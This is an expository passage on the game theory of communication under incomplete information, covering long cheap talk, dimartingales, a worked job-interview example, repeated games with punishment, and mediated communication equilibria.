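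By the theorem, $(x, \beta)$ is an equilibrium payoff of the long cheap talk game with prior $p$ if and only if some dimartingale starts at $(p, x, \beta)$ and converges to a limit $(p_\infty, x_\infty, \beta_\infty)$ such that, with probability one, $(x_\infty, \beta_\infty)$ is an equilibrium payoff of the game without talk at belief $p_\infty$. If $p_\infty$ rules out a type, that type's entry in $x_\infty$ may be any number at least as high as the payoff she could get by imitating the other types. The di-span of a set is the set of all starting points from which a dimartingale can reach it.

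One half of the proof turns a dimartingale into an equilibrium. The sender randomises as the splitting lemma prescribes when the belief changes, and the players hold a jointly controlled lottery when the payoffs change. At the end, they play the equilibrium that the dimartingale's limit specifies for the game without talk. No choice of message changes the sender's expected payoff, and she can't influence the lotteries, so she can't gain by choosing a different message.

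The other half starts from an equilibrium and constructs the path. After each round, we record the receiver's belief and the payoff each type of sender could expect from then on. The players speak simultaneously, but we can split the round into two steps and consider the sender's message first. The message may change the belief, but each type that sends it expects the same payoff as from any other message she uses. If a type would never send it, the message rules her out, and we can raise her recorded payoff to its level before the message without affecting anyone's behaviour. The recorded list of payoffs therefore stays the same.

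The receiver doesn't know the state, so his message can't change the belief about it, but it may change the sender's expected payoff. Over the conversation, the belief and the expected payoffs form a bounded martingale, so they converge. The players then act on the limiting belief, and their actions must form an equilibrium of the game without talk, or one of them would deviate.

The result depends on having only one informed player. Amitai shows that when both players have private information, the number of available messages matters. For every $n$, some equilibrium payoffs require at least $n$ different messages in a round.

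The theorem is also hard to apply. In *Straight Talk*, Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017) call it "as beautiful as it is intractable" for the continuous model they study, which the theorem's assumptions don't cover. Computing the di-span seems to them as hard as finding every equilibrium directly.

### The four frogs

A dimartingale may need an unlimited number of steps. Aumann and Hart (1986), in *Bi-Convexity and Bi-Martingales*, studied these paths as geometric objects, and their best-known example has the nickname "four frogs". Draw a plane in which the horizontal axis stands for the belief and the vertical axis for the sender's payoff. The target set has four points:

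$$(-1,-3), \quad (-3,1), \quad (1,3), \quad (3,-1).$$

The numbers are only coordinates, so a belief of −3 is not a probability. Each step of the path must be horizontal or vertical, and its possible end points must average to its starting point.

A path with a fixed maximum number of steps can't be certain to end in the target set unless it starts there. If the last step is horizontal, its possible end points all have the same height, and if it is vertical, they all have the same horizontal coordinate. No two of the four points share either coordinate, so the last step can lead to only one of them. Since the step's end points average to its starting point, the path must already have been at that point. The same argument applies to each earlier step, back to the start.

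Without a maximum, it is possible to start at $(-1,-1)$. The path goes round a square, and at each corner it has an even chance of leaving:

- From $(-1,-1)$ it moves vertically, to the target $(-1,-3)$ or to $(-1,1)$.
- From $(-1,1)$ it moves horizontally, to the target $(-3,1)$ or to $(1,1)$.
- From $(1,1)$ it moves vertically, to the target $(1,3)$ or to $(1,-1)$.
- From $(1,-1)$ it moves horizontally, to the target $(3,-1)$ or back to $(-1,-1)$.

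The path stops with probability 1/2 at each step, so it eventually stops with probability one. In the first lap, it stops at the four targets with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. With probability 1/16 it completes the lap and starts again. The overall probabilities are therefore 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15. Their weighted average is

$$\tfrac{8}{15}(-1,-3) + \tfrac{4}{15}(-3,1) + \tfrac{2}{15}(1,3) + \tfrac{1}{15}(3,-1) = (-1,-1),$$

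as it has to be for a martingale.

### A job interview without a deadline

Forges showed in 1984 that this pattern can arise in a sender-receiver game. At Aumann's suggestion, she later gave the types and actions a concrete meaning in *Equilibria with Communication in a Job Market Example* (Forges 1990). An applicant talks to an employer, who decides whether to hire her and for which position. The applicant's type is her taste for different mixes of tasks, not her ability. The following payoffs, with the applicant's first, give a version of this example that we can check entirely by hand.

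| | Position A | Position B | No job | Position C | Position D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 6, 10 | 10, 9 | 0, 7 | 4, 4 | 3, 0 |
| Type 2 | 3, 0 | 4, 4 | 0, 7 | 10, 9 | 6, 10 |

Let $p$ be the employer's probability that the applicant is type 1. The employer's best choice is D for $p$ up to 1/5, C up to 2/5, no job up to 3/5, B up to 4/5 and A above that. An applicant of type 1 likes position B best, but the employer gives it to her only if he is fairly sure, but not certain, that she is type 1. If he knows that she is type 1, he gives her A.

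At a prior of 1/2, a single message can lead to only two outcomes. If the applicant babbles, she doesn't get a job and her payoff is 0. If she tells the truth, each type gets 6.

Adding rounds doesn't help as long as the number of rounds has a limit. The following payoff lists for the applicant's two types show this.

| Employer's belief $p$ | Payoff lists |
|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1/5 | The segment from (3, 6) to (6, 6) |
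| From 1/5, below 2/5 | The triangle with corners (3, 6), (4, 10), (6, 6) |
| Exactly 2/5 | The triangle with corners (0, 0), (4, 10), (6, 6) |
| Between 2/5 and 3/5 | The segment from (0, 0) to (6, 6) |

For beliefs of 3/5 and above, the two types swap roles. At $p = 0$, type 2 gets 6. The employer has ruled out type 1, so the entry for type 1 can be any number that is at least 3. The same holds at $p = 1$ with the types swapped.

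Together these lists include everything the applicant can get without talk. A lottery combines lists at the same belief, and the set at each belief is convex, so lotteries add nothing new. A signal combines different beliefs at which the same list is available. In this collection, the beliefs at which any given list is available form an interval, so signals add nothing either. So neither type can get more than 6 at a prior of 1/2, however many rounds the players agree on in advance.

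Both types can get 7 if the conversation has no deadline. The four frogs appear in the game if we set $p = (h+3)/6$, where $h$ is the horizontal coordinate, and let the vertical coordinate $v$ stand for payoffs of $(7+v, 7-v)$.

| Frog | Belief $p$ | Employer's choice | Payoffs of types 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −3) | 1/3 | C | (4, 10) |
| (−3, 1) | 0 | D | (8, 6) |
| (1, 3) | 2/3 | B | (10, 4) |
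| (3, −1) | 1 | A | (6, 8) |

In the second and fourth rows, the 8 belongs to a type that the employer has ruled out. That type would get only 3 from the position in question, so she doesn't want to imitate the other type.

The conversation opens with a joint coin toss, which decides whether it will give the types (6, 8) or the mirror image (8, 6). Suppose it is to give (6, 8). It then goes as follows:

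1. Type 1 identifies herself with probability 1/2 and gets position A. If nobody does so, the employer's belief in type 1 falls to 1/3.
2. The players toss the joint coin. On heads, the applicant gets position C, which pays (4, 10). On tails, the conversation continues with expected payoffs of (8, 6).
3. Type 2 identifies herself with probability 3/4 and gets position D. Otherwise the belief rises to 2/3.
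4. They toss again. On heads, the applicant gets position B, which pays (10, 4). On tails, they continue with expected payoffs of (6, 8).
5. Type 1 identifies herself with probability 3/4 and gets position A. Otherwise the belief falls to 1/3 and they return to step 2.

Each type is willing to randomise when the instructions require it. For example, at step 3 type 2 gets 6 if she identifies herself. If she keeps quiet, she has an even chance of 4 from position B and 8 from further talk, which also averages 6. The 8 is her average payoff at step 2, where she has an even chance of 10 from position C and 6 from continuing. From step 2 onwards, the conversation ends with probability 1/2 at every step, so the probability that it continues beyond ten more steps is 1/1024. But if there were a final round, no position the employer was willing to offer then would give the types the expected payoffs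 that the earlier steps rely on.

The applicant gains at the employer's expense, since the employer expects about 8.67 from this conversation, compared with 10 when the applicant tells the truth. Both sides gain in a variant of Forges's example that Simon published in 2002. Forges reports that when Simon's game has no deadline, one equilibrium gives both players a higher ex ante payoff than any equilibrium with a bounded number of rounds.

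### How much a mediator would add

In this version of the job interview, the applicant's highest ex ante payoff from talk at a prior of 1/2 is 7. This limit comes from the sum of the two types' expected payoffs. If the conversation ends while the employer is still uncertain, the sum is at most 14, and he can reach 14 only by giving the applicant position B or C.

Suppose some conversation started from a higher total, and let $M$ be the highest total possible at any belief other than 0 or 1. (If no conversation reaches $M$, the same argument works approximately.) Signals don't change the total and lotteries don't change its average, so if a conversation starts at $M$, its total never falls below $M$. The conversation must therefore always end with the employer certain of the type.

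If the applicant is type 1, the conversation then ends with position A and the payoff list $(6, M-6)$. If she is type 2, it ends with position D and the list $(M-6, 6)$. For each type, the average list at the end must equal the list at the beginning, because signals don't change the list and the lotteries don't depend on the type. Both types begin with the same list, so $(6, M-6)$ would have to equal $(M-6, 6)$. This requires $M = 12$, which contradicts the assumption that $M$ is above 14.

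A mediator can do better by asking the applicant for her type, then recommending that type's favourite position with probability 4/5 and the other type's favourite with probability 1/5. When the mediator recommends B, the employer believes with probability 4/5 that she is type 1, so B is one of his best choices. The case of C is symmetrical. The applicant expects $\tfrac45 \cdot 10 + \tfrac15 \cdot 4 = 8.8$ if she reports her type honestly and only 5.2 if she lies, so she tells the truth.

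This is also the persuasion value, since the employer's best choice never gives the applicant more than 8.8 on average, whatever the employer believes. She can't produce the mediator's recommendation herself, because type 1 would have to ask for position C one time in five even though she strictly prefers B.

In the original job-market example too, Forges found that a mediator allows some payoffs that plain conversation can't achieve. Correlated signals can replace the mediator, so the applicant's best payoffs in the version above, at a prior of 1/2, are as follows.

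| Arrangement | Applicant's best ex ante payoff |
|---|---|
| No talk | 0 |
| One message, or any fixed number of rounds | 6 |
| Talk without a deadline, $N(\tfrac12)$ | 7 |
| Correlated signals or a mediator, $C(\tfrac12)$ | 8.8 |
| Persuasion | 8.8 |

### Talk that never ends

The job interview has no deadline, but it ends with probability one. The theorem also allows a dimartingale that converges without ever reaching its limit. The players would then talk for infinitely many rounds, with smaller and smaller changes in beliefs and payoffs, and act afterwards. Amitai's formal model allows this because the players' actions may depend on the entire infinite sequence of messages.

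Forges wrote in 2019 that no example of a game illustrates this pattern, and that everlasting talk is "hard to justify" as a description of conversation. The geometry of dimartingales doesn't rule it out, but no one had yet settled whether an actual game could ever require it.

### When the sender can prove her type

Long conversations also help when the sender has evidence. Forges and Koessler study games in which she can prove some or all of what she knows, for example with a document. She can stay silent, but she cannot present false evidence.

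Forges and Koessler use the five-action game above with the original payoffs. In state 1, the sender gets 5 instead of 0 from action 1, and in state 2 she gets 6 instead of 0 from action 5. Each type would now gain by pretending to be the other, so the final signal in the three-round conversation is no longer credible. Without evidence, the only equilibrium outcome is action 3, which gives the sender 0. They note that even a mediator couldn't improve on this.

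Suppose the sender can prove her type, but only in a single message. If she always does so, the receiver takes action 5 when she is type 1 and action 1 when she is type 2, which gives the two types payoffs of 2 and 1 respectively. In a better equilibrium, type 1 presents proof with probability 1/3 and type 2 stays silent. After silence, the receiver believes the state is 1 with probability 2/5. He then takes action 2 with probability 2/3 and action 3 with probability 1/3, which gives each type an expected payoff of 2. Type 1 is willing to randomise because she also gets 2 when she presents proof and the receiver takes action 5. No equilibrium with a single message gives either type a payoff above 2.

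If she can wait before presenting proof, both types can get 3. The players follow the same three steps as before: an unproven and deliberately unreliable message, a joint coin toss, and disclosure if the coin lands on tails. But she now has to prove the state in the last round. If she stays silent then, the receiver takes action 3 and she gets 0, so she presents the proof. Action 3 is reasonable for him if her unexpected silence leaves him thinking the two states are about equally likely.

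The timing matters because she cannot take back proof of the state. If she revealed the state at the start, she could no longer create the partial uncertainty that leads to actions 2 and 4. But she must be able to reveal it later, because otherwise the coin toss would have no unattractive outcome to offset the appeal of action 4.

Forges and Koessler also characterise the equilibrium payoffs of longer conversations of this kind with dimartingales. They need one condition that Aumann and Hart's theorem does not have. At every stage, the sender's expected payoff must be high enough that no type would rather prove something at once and accept the worst response the receiver could then give.

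## Repeated games: actions as messages and the threat of punishment

In long cheap talk, the players exchange messages before making the only decision that affects their payoffs. In a repeated game, they have no separate messages. They choose actions at every stage and use them to convey information, earn payoffs and punish anyone who breaks an agreement.

The rules are as described earlier, except that the informed player's actions may now affect payoffs. Let $U^k(i,j)$ and $V^k(i,j)$ be the payoffs of the informed and the uninformed player in state $k$ when she plays $i$ and he plays $j$. She can still use her actions in the early stages to send messages without lowering her long-run average payoff, because those stages don't count towards it. With two actions, she can send any of 1,024 messages in ten stages.

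### What the informed player can secure

An agreement holds only if each player expects at least as much from keeping it as from breaking it and then being punished as harshly as the other player can manage. To find the harshest punishment for the informed player, suppose her opponent wants only to keep her payoff down. Forges illustrates this case with a game in which the uninformed player loses whatever the informed player wins. The table gives the informed player's payoffs.

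| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, she plays High | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| State 1, she plays Low | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| State 2, she plays High | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| State 2, she plays Low | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose the two states are equally likely. If the players met only once, the informed player would play High in state 1 and Low in state 2, and her expected payoff would be 1 whatever the other player did. If the game is repeated and she keeps playing this way, he learns the state from her first action. From then on he plays Centre in state 1 and Left in state 2, and she gets 0. If she ignores her information instead, he plays Right at every stage, and she again gets 0 on average.

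She does better by using only part of her information. Suppose she picks a row at the start and keeps to it throughout. She picks High with probability 3/4 in state 1 and 1/4 in state 2. After High, he assigns probability 3/4 to state 1. Her average payoff is then 1.5 if he plays Left and 0.5 if he plays Centre or Right. Low is symmetrical, so she guarantees herself an average payoff of at least 0.5.

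In general, let

$$f(q) = \min_y \max_x \sum_k q^k\, U^k(x,y),$$

where $x$ and $y$ are mixed actions. This is the payoff she can secure at belief $q$ if she plays the same way in every state. In Forges's example, with $q$ as the probability of state 1, $f(q)$ is the smallest of $2q$, $2(1-q)$ and $|2q-1|$. Its graph is the letter M from the earlier four-action example. By the splitting lemma, she can first move his belief and then play without revealing anything more, so she can secure $\mathrm{cav}\,f(p)$. She doesn't have to be indifferent between her messages, because a strategy that secures 1/2 on average does so even if one type would have preferred the other row.

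Aumann and Maschler proved in 1966 that the informed player can't secure more than $\mathrm{cav}\,f(p)$. Renault's proof in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* uses a limit on how much the uninformed player's beliefs can move. The probability he assigns to state $k$ is a martingale between 0 and 1, so the expected sum of its squared changes can't exceed $p^k(1-p^k)$, however long the game lasts. The more her action depends on the state, the more his belief moves, so at most stages she must play almost the same way in every state. At those stages he can hold her payoff to about $f$ at his current belief, and the average of $f$ over his beliefs is at most $\mathrm{cav}\,f(p)$.

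The proof also shows how much a finite horizon can matter. If no payoff exceeds $M$ in absolute value, her value in the game with $T$ stages is at most

$$\mathrm{cav}\,f(p) + \frac{M}{\sqrt{T}} \sum_k \sqrt{p^k(1-p^k)}.$$

In Forges's example, with equally likely states, this bound is $\tfrac12 + 2/\sqrt{T}$. The informed player can secure 1 in a single stage but at most 0.52 per stage over 10,000 stages.

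### How to punish every type at once

Renault's argument doesn't give the uninformed player a way to punish. To update his belief, he must know the informed player's strategy, and once she breaks an agreement, he no longer knows it. David Blackwell's theory of approachability, published in 1956, solves this problem. The uninformed player doesn't know the state, but he has seen all the actions, so he can calculate what the informed player's average payoff so far would be in each state. He can then try to keep all of these averages low at once.

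Take a list of targets $x = (x^k)$, one for each type. He can hold every type to her target in the long run if and only if

$$\sum_k q^k x^k \ge f(q) \quad \text{for every belief } q.$$

The condition is necessary because, if it fails at some $q$, she can ignore the state and always play the mixed action that secures $f(q)$. Her weighted average payoff then exceeds the weighted average of the targets, so at least one type gets more than her target.

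When the condition holds, he proceeds as follows at each stage:

1. He calculates by how much her average payoff in each state exceeds the target, and counts zero where it doesn't.
2. He divides these excesses by their sum, which gives weights $q$.
3. He plays a mixed action that keeps her weighted payoff at this stage to $f(q)$ or less.

Because $f(q)$ is at most the weighted target, this choice pushes the averages back towards the targets, at least in expectation. Let $d_t$ be the distance between the list of averages and the nearest list that meets all the targets, and let $L$ be the greatest possible length of a one-stage payoff list. If $d_t$ is positive, then

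$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[d_{t+1}^2\bigr] \le \Bigl(\frac{t}{t+1}\Bigr)^2 d_t^2 + \frac{4L^2}{(t+1)^2},$$

and the expected distance after $t$ stages is therefore at most $2L/\sqrt{t}$. In Forges's example $L$ is 2, so after 10,000 stages the expected distance is at most 0.04.

With equally likely states, his targets in that example are 1/2 for each type. Suppose she would have averaged 0.8 so far in state 1 and 0.6 in state 2. The excesses are 0.3 and 0.1, so the weights are 3/4 and 1/4. He can play Centre, which pays her 0 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, for a weighted average of 1/2. This lowers the larger excess but raises the smaller one.

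If the uninformed player knew the state, he could hold the informed player to 0 by playing Centre in state 1 and Left in state 2. Without knowing it, he can't hold both of her types to 0, since $f(\tfrac14) = \tfrac12$. He can hold them to (1/2, 1/2), to (0, 2) by always playing Centre, or to (2, 0) by always playing Left. A punishment for the informed player is therefore a list of payoffs, one for each type, and he may have to be lenient with one type to be harsh with another.

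The punishment for the uninformed player is a single number. Let $g(q)$ be the payoff he can secure at belief $q$ when the informed player plays the same way in every state. If she uses her information against him, she can hold him to $\mathrm{vex}\,g(p)$, where $\mathrm{vex}\,g$ is the largest convex function that is nowhere above $g$. In the example, he can secure 0 at a belief of 1/2 if she reveals nothing, but she can hold him to −1/2 by revealing part of her information.

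### Agreements that reveal nothing

In the simplest kind of agreement, the players follow a fixed sequence of actions that doesn't depend on the state. Let $\pi(i,j)$ be the share of stages at which they play the pair $(i,j)$. Type $k$ then gets $x^k = \sum_{i,j} \pi(i,j)U^k(i,j)$, and the uninformed player expects $\beta = \sum_k p^k \sum_{i,j} \pi(i,j)V^k(i,j)$. Each player notices any departure from the sequence immediately and can punish it for the rest of the game. The agreement is therefore an equilibrium if and only if

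$$\sum_k q^k x^k \ge f(q) \ \text{ for every } q, \qquad \beta \ge \mathrm{vex}\,g(p).$$

This extends the folk theorem for games with complete information, under which every feasible payoff that gives each player at least their punishment level is an equilibrium payoff.

The threat of revealing information can sustain an agreement in which the informed player never reveals her information. In Forges's example with equally likely states, suppose the players spend a quarter of the time on each of the pairs (High, Left), (High, Centre), (High, Right) and (Low, Right). Both types of the informed player then get 1/2, and the uninformed player gets −1/2. He could get 0 by always playing Right if she kept to rows that don't depend on the state. But once he deviates, she can start using her information and hold him to −1/2, so he has nothing to gain.

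Sometimes there is no such equilibrium. Suppose the informed player gets 1 when her action matches the state and 0 when it doesn't, whatever the uninformed player does. Each type can guarantee herself 1 by always matching the state. A fixed sequence of actions that matches state 1 for a share $\tau$ of the time pays the two types $\tau$ and $1-\tau$, which can't both be 1. So unless the prior rules out one of the states, she has to use her information, and her actions reveal it.

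### Joint plans

In a joint plan, the informed player sends one message through her early actions, and the players then follow an agreement that reveals nothing more. Each message $s$ leads to a posterior $p_s$ and an agreement $\pi_s$. Let $x^k$ be the highest payoff that type $k$ could get from any of the messages. The plan is an equilibrium if it meets three conditions:

- Type $k$ gets exactly $x^k$ from every message that she sends with positive probability.
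- The list $x$ satisfies the condition $\sum_k q^k x^k \ge f(q)$ for every $q$.
- After each message $s$, the uninformed player expects at least $\mathrm{vex}\,g(p_s)$.

The first condition is the same indifference condition as in one-message cheap talk, and the others ensure that punishment deters both players. In the matching game, the informed player reveals the state through her early actions and then always matches it.

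A joint plan may need more messages than there are states, but Hart proves that one extra message is always enough. He gives an example with two states that requires three messages. In the example's equilibria that give the informed player 0, the uninformed player's posterior probability of state 1 can only be 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. He gets 0 if it is 1/2 and 1 if it is 1/3 or 2/3. With a prior of 1/2, his expected payoff can be exactly 1/2 only if all three posteriors occur, with probability 1/2 for the posterior of 1/2 and 1/4 for each of the others. But both players would be at least as well off without the message that leads to a posterior of 1/2. Hart shows that, in general, a joint plan needs no more messages than there are states if no other joint plan is better for one player without being worse for the other.

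Aumann, Maschler and Stearns didn't know whether every game has a joint plan equilibrium. Sylvain Sorin proved in 1983 that one exists when there are two states, and Simon, Spież and Toruńczyk extended the result to any finite number of states in 1995. In their proof, they consider which lists of payoffs, one for each type of the informed player, could come from agreements that the uninformed player would accept at each belief. They then show that some set of beliefs averages to the prior and is compatible with a single list, except for the entries of types that a belief rules out.

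They proved that these beliefs exist with a new theorem in topology. It resembles the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, which implies that two opposite points on the Earth's surface always have the same temperature and air pressure, but neither theorem implies the other (Simon, Spież and Toruńczyk, 2019, *Games of Incomplete Information and Myopic Equilibria*). Because these beliefs exist, one round of signalling is always enough for an equilibrium to exist, although the informed player's best equilibrium may need many more rounds.

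### Hart's theorem

Hart's theorem characterises all the Nash equilibrium payoffs. Let $G$ be the set of triples $(p, x, \beta)$ for which $(x, \beta)$ is the payoff of an agreement that reveals nothing and is an equilibrium at belief $p$. If $p$ rules out a type, that type's entry in $x$ may be higher than the agreement would pay her. By the theorem, $(x, \beta)$ is an equilibrium payoff of the repeated game with prior $p$ if and only if some dimartingale starts at $(p, x, \beta)$ and converges with probability one to a point in $G$.

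Hart turns an equilibrium into a dimartingale by following the belief and the expected payoffs through the game and splitting each stage into two steps, as in the proof for cheap talk. Average payoffs may not converge, so he uses a Banach limit, which assigns a value to every bounded sequence and agrees with the ordinary limit when one exists. The belief does converge, so the informed player eventually plays almost the same way in every state. From then on, the players' payoffs are close to those of an agreement that reveals nothing. Neither player's expected payoff can ever fall below the punishment level, because that player would then deviate. The dimartingale's limit is therefore in $G$.

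For the other direction, Hart constructs an equilibrium from a given dimartingale. The players communicate only at stages $n!$ (1, 2, 6, 24 and so on). At each one, they take one step along the dimartingale's path, either by a signal from the informed player or by a jointly controlled lottery. Two actions per player are enough for either method. Between these stages, they play pairs of actions in proportions that suit the current point on the path.

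These gaps grow so fast that only the latest one matters. By stage 10! (3,628,800), the first 9! stages make up only a tenth of the game. The average payoffs therefore follow the latest agreement and converge to the intended limit. If a player detectably departs from the plan, the other punishes them forever. A player can deviate undetected only by changing the odds of a signal or their part of a lottery, and neither brings any gain.

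The punishments must deter both players at every point on the path, even though the theorem requires only that the limit be in $G$. The informed player's condition, $\sum_k q^k x^k \ge f(q)$, is linear in $x$. If every possible limit satisfies it, so does the current list, which is their average. For the uninformed player,

$$\beta_t = \mathbb{E}[\beta_\infty] \ge \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{vex}\,g(p_\infty)] \ge \mathrm{vex}\,g(p_t),$$

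where the expectations are conditional on the history up to $t$ and the last step holds because $\mathrm{vex}\,g$ is convex.

Long cheap talk and repeated games thus use the same kind of path, but the path has to end in different places. When a conversation between a sender and a receiver ends, the receiver takes an action that is optimal given his belief. In a repeated game he may settle for worse actions, because punishment would be worse still. Once the informed player has finished signalling, she must keep acting as if she didn't know the state, even if she could gain in the short run by using what she knows. At some beliefs no such agreement may be possible, and the path can't end there. Communication that never ends is less strange in a repeated game than in a conversation, because the players earn payoffs between messages instead of waiting for a final decision.

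### When actions are only messages

In a repeated game of pure information transmission, the informed player's actions affect nobody's payoff. Punishment then plays no part in equilibrium, because of the shapes of the functions $f$ and $g$. Write $a$ for the uninformed player's action, as in the basic decision problem. Then

$$f(q) = \min_a \sum_k q^k U^k(a), \qquad g(q) = \max_a \sum_k q^k V^k(a).$$

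The function $f$ is concave because it is a minimum of linear functions, so revealing information can't help the informed player defend herself. Any mixture of the uninformed player's actions gives her a list $x$ with $\sum_k q^k x^k \ge f(q)$ for every $q$, so her punishment condition always holds.

The function $g$ is a maximum of linear functions, so it is convex and $\mathrm{vex}\,g = g$. The uninformed player can therefore always secure the payoff from his best action. In an agreement that reveals nothing, he gets that much only if he plays actions that are optimal at his belief in all but a negligible share of the stages. In the job interview, an employer with a belief of 1/2 expects 7 from hiring nobody and 6.5 from offering position B or C. The applicant can't threaten him into accepting 6.5, because nothing she does can lower his payoff.

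The agreements that reveal nothing therefore give the informed player the same payoffs that a sender gets from babbling at the same belief, and at least one such agreement exists at every belief. Joint plans correspond to one-message equilibria, and two signals with a lottery between them correspond to a three-round conversation. For example, if the employer chooses a position at every stage forever and the applicant's actions are only signals, her best Nash payoff at a prior of 1/2 is still 7, as in talk without a deadline. Because of this equivalence, Forges could obtain results about conversation by studying correlated equilibrium in repeated games.

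### Correlation when the informed player's actions matter

Forges returned to the general repeated game in 1988 and characterised both its correlated equilibria and its communication equilibria, in which a mediator can take part throughout. The comparison with Nash equilibrium is simple in games with known own payoffs, where each player's payoff depends only on the actions and on that player's own type. With one informed player, the uninformed player's payoff function $V^k$ is then the same function $V$ in every state, so he cares about the state only because it affects how the informed player behaves.

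Koren and Shalev independently showed that, in undiscounted games of this kind, every Nash equilibrium payoff also arises from an equilibrium in which the informed player reveals her type at once. *Some Asymptotic Results in Discounted Repeated Games of One-Sided Incomplete Information* (Cripps and Thomas, 2000) sets out Shalev's conditions. Each type has an agreement $\pi_k$, and no type prefers another type's agreement. The resulting list of payoffs satisfies the informed player's punishment condition. The uninformed player gets at least his secure payoff $v$ from each agreement, not just on average over the types.

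Pęski (2008) explains in *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side* why the uninformed player must get $v$ against every type of the informed player. Suppose he got less than $v$ against type 1 and more against type 2. The two types would then have to keep behaving differently, so he would eventually recognise type 1. From then on he could secure $v$, and the stages it took to learn her type would not affect his long-run average payoff.

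Forges found in 1992 that the communication equilibria of these games also give the same payoffs as equilibria with full revelation. Nash and communication equilibria therefore give the same payoffs, and correlated signals can't raise anyone's payoff. The reasoning above suggests that this is because, even with a mediator, the uninformed player sees the informed player's actions and can fall back on $v$, and each type can still imitate another.

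In this case, the informed player gets her best payoff when each type chooses the agreement it likes best among those that pay the uninformed player at least $v$. All types choose from the same set, so no type prefers another's agreement. In a proof about which payoffs are possible, Pęski shows that these choices also satisfy the informed player's punishment condition. The informed player therefore gets as much as she could if her type were known from the start.

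In the following game, each cell lists the payoffs of type 1, type 2 and the uninformed player.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 0, 3 | 0, 4, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 4, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |

The uninformed player can secure 3/4 by playing Left with probability 1/4. Type 1's best agreement is (Bottom, Left) three quarters of the time and (Top, Left) the rest, which gives her 3.25 and him 3/4. Type 2's is (Top, Right) three quarters of the time and (Top, Left) the rest, which gives her 3 and him 3/4. If the types are equally likely, her ex ante payoff is 3.125, and no device or mediator can raise it.

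This result doesn't extend to sender-receiver games, where the receiver's payoff depends on the state. Otherwise he would have nothing to learn. In the job interview, for example, the employer's payoff depends on the applicant's type, and correlated signals raise the applicant's payoff from 7 to 8.8. When both players have private types, an equilibrium may not exist even if each player knows their own payoffs. Koren constructed an example without one.

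### When early payoffs count

The theory so far relies on early stages that don't count toward the payoff. If the first stage does count, an action that works well as a message may lower the payoff of the player who takes it. Abraham Neyman asked whether an equilibrium still exists if finitely many early stages each have a fixed weight and the undiscounted game that follows has the remaining weight. Simon and colleagues proved that one always does, though they write that their first answer was "definitively not!", because the existence proofs for finite and infinite games use such different mathematics.

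Forges's example with equally likely states shows the trade-off that early payoffs create. Suppose the informed player plays the row that suits the state with probability $s$ at the first stage. She then secures $2s-1$ at that stage and, if $s$ is at least 3/4, an average of $2(1-s)$ afterwards. If the first stage has a weight of one third, her best choice is $s = 3/4$, which gives her 1/2 overall, as in the undiscounted game. If it has a weight of two thirds, her best choice is to reveal the state immediately ($s = 1$), which gives her 1 at the first stage and 0 afterwards, or 2/3 overall.

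With ordinary discounting every stage has some weight, and the results for games with known own payoffs depend on which player is more patient. Cripps and Thomas keep the uninformed player's discount factor fixed and let the informed player become extremely patient. Her equilibrium payoffs then come close to satisfying Shalev's conditions for the undiscounted game. If the uninformed player is doing worse than $v$ against her true type, he must be wrong about how she will behave in the near future. By a theorem of Fudenberg and Levine, he is very unlikely to make more than a limited number of such mistakes, and the stages they take up have little effect on the payoff of a sufficiently patient opponent.

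If both players are equally patient, a slight doubt about the informed player's type need not matter much. Suppose one type is almost certain, and the game where that type is known has feasible payoffs strictly above the punishment levels. Cripps and Thomas show that patient players can get close to any such payoffs. Without discounting, a slight doubt can rule out many payoffs, because type 1 must get at least as much as she would by imitating type 2, however unlikely type 2 is.

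Pęski characterises the equilibrium payoffs of equally patient players when there are two types and their payoffs can vary enough. As the players become more patient, the set of equilibrium payoffs approaches a limit that contains all the undiscounted equilibrium payoffs and usually others, because the uninformed player no longer needs to get $v$ against every type. Suppose $v$ is 1, and the game opens with a long phase that gives him 0 and has a quarter of the total weight. The informed player then reveals her type, and he gets 1 against type 1 and 3 against type 2. If the types are equally likely, he expects $\tfrac34 \cdot 2 = 1.5$ at the start, which is more than $v$, so he is willing to wait. But against type 1 he gets only 0.75 overall. Without discounting, the opening phase would have no weight, and he would get 1 against type 1.

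He also shows that patient players can get close to every Nash equilibrium payoff with a bounded number of revelations. Pęski (2014), in *Repeated games with incomplete information and discounting*, extends this to many types and to several informed players. The extension requires enough equilibria in which everyone reveals their type at the start and is willing to do so whatever the others' types. Almost all games with one informed player and known own payoffs meet this requirement. The number of revelations is finite but can be large. In a bargaining example, whatever number is fixed in advance, some efficient equilibria need more revelations.

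These results assume that each player knows their own payoffs, but the employer's payoff depends on what the applicant knows. So the results don't determine how much of the applicant's gain from talk without a deadline, or from correlated signals, would remain if she and the employer discounted the future.

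## How private correlated signals do the work of a mediator

In the job interview, a mediator could raise the applicant's best payoff from 7 to 8.8, but had to ask for her type before making a recommendation. A correlation device takes no input from the players, so its signals can't depend on her type. In 1985 Forges proved that such a device can still achieve every payoff a mediator can, and that the sender then needs only one message.

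### Honesty and obedience

Suppose the sender reports a type to a mediator, who recommends an action to the receiver. Let $\delta(a \mid k)$ be the probability that the mediator recommends action $a$ after a report of type $k$. Both players know these probabilities in advance. The mediator can't check the report, and the receiver can ignore the recommendation. The rule $\delta$ is a communication equilibrium if honest reporting and obedience are best replies to each other.

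Honesty requires that, for every pair of types $k$ and $k'$,

$$\sum_a \delta(a \mid k)\,U^k(a) \;\ge\; \sum_a \delta(a \mid k')\,U^k(a).$$

Obedience requires that, for every recommended action $a$ and every alternative $b$,

$$\sum_k p^k\,\delta(a \mid k)\,\bigl[V^k(a) - V^k(b)\bigr] \;\ge\; 0.$$

Dividing the second condition by the total probability of recommending $a$ turns the weights $p^k\delta(a \mid k)$ into the receiver's posterior. So obedience means that each recommended action is optimal for the receiver given the posterior after that recommendation.

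All these inequalities are linear in $\delta$, so finding the sender's best communication equilibrium is a linear programme, as Salamanca Lugo (2016) points out in *The Value of Mediated Communication*. With two types and four actions, the programme has eight unknown probabilities, two honesty conditions and twelve obedience conditions.

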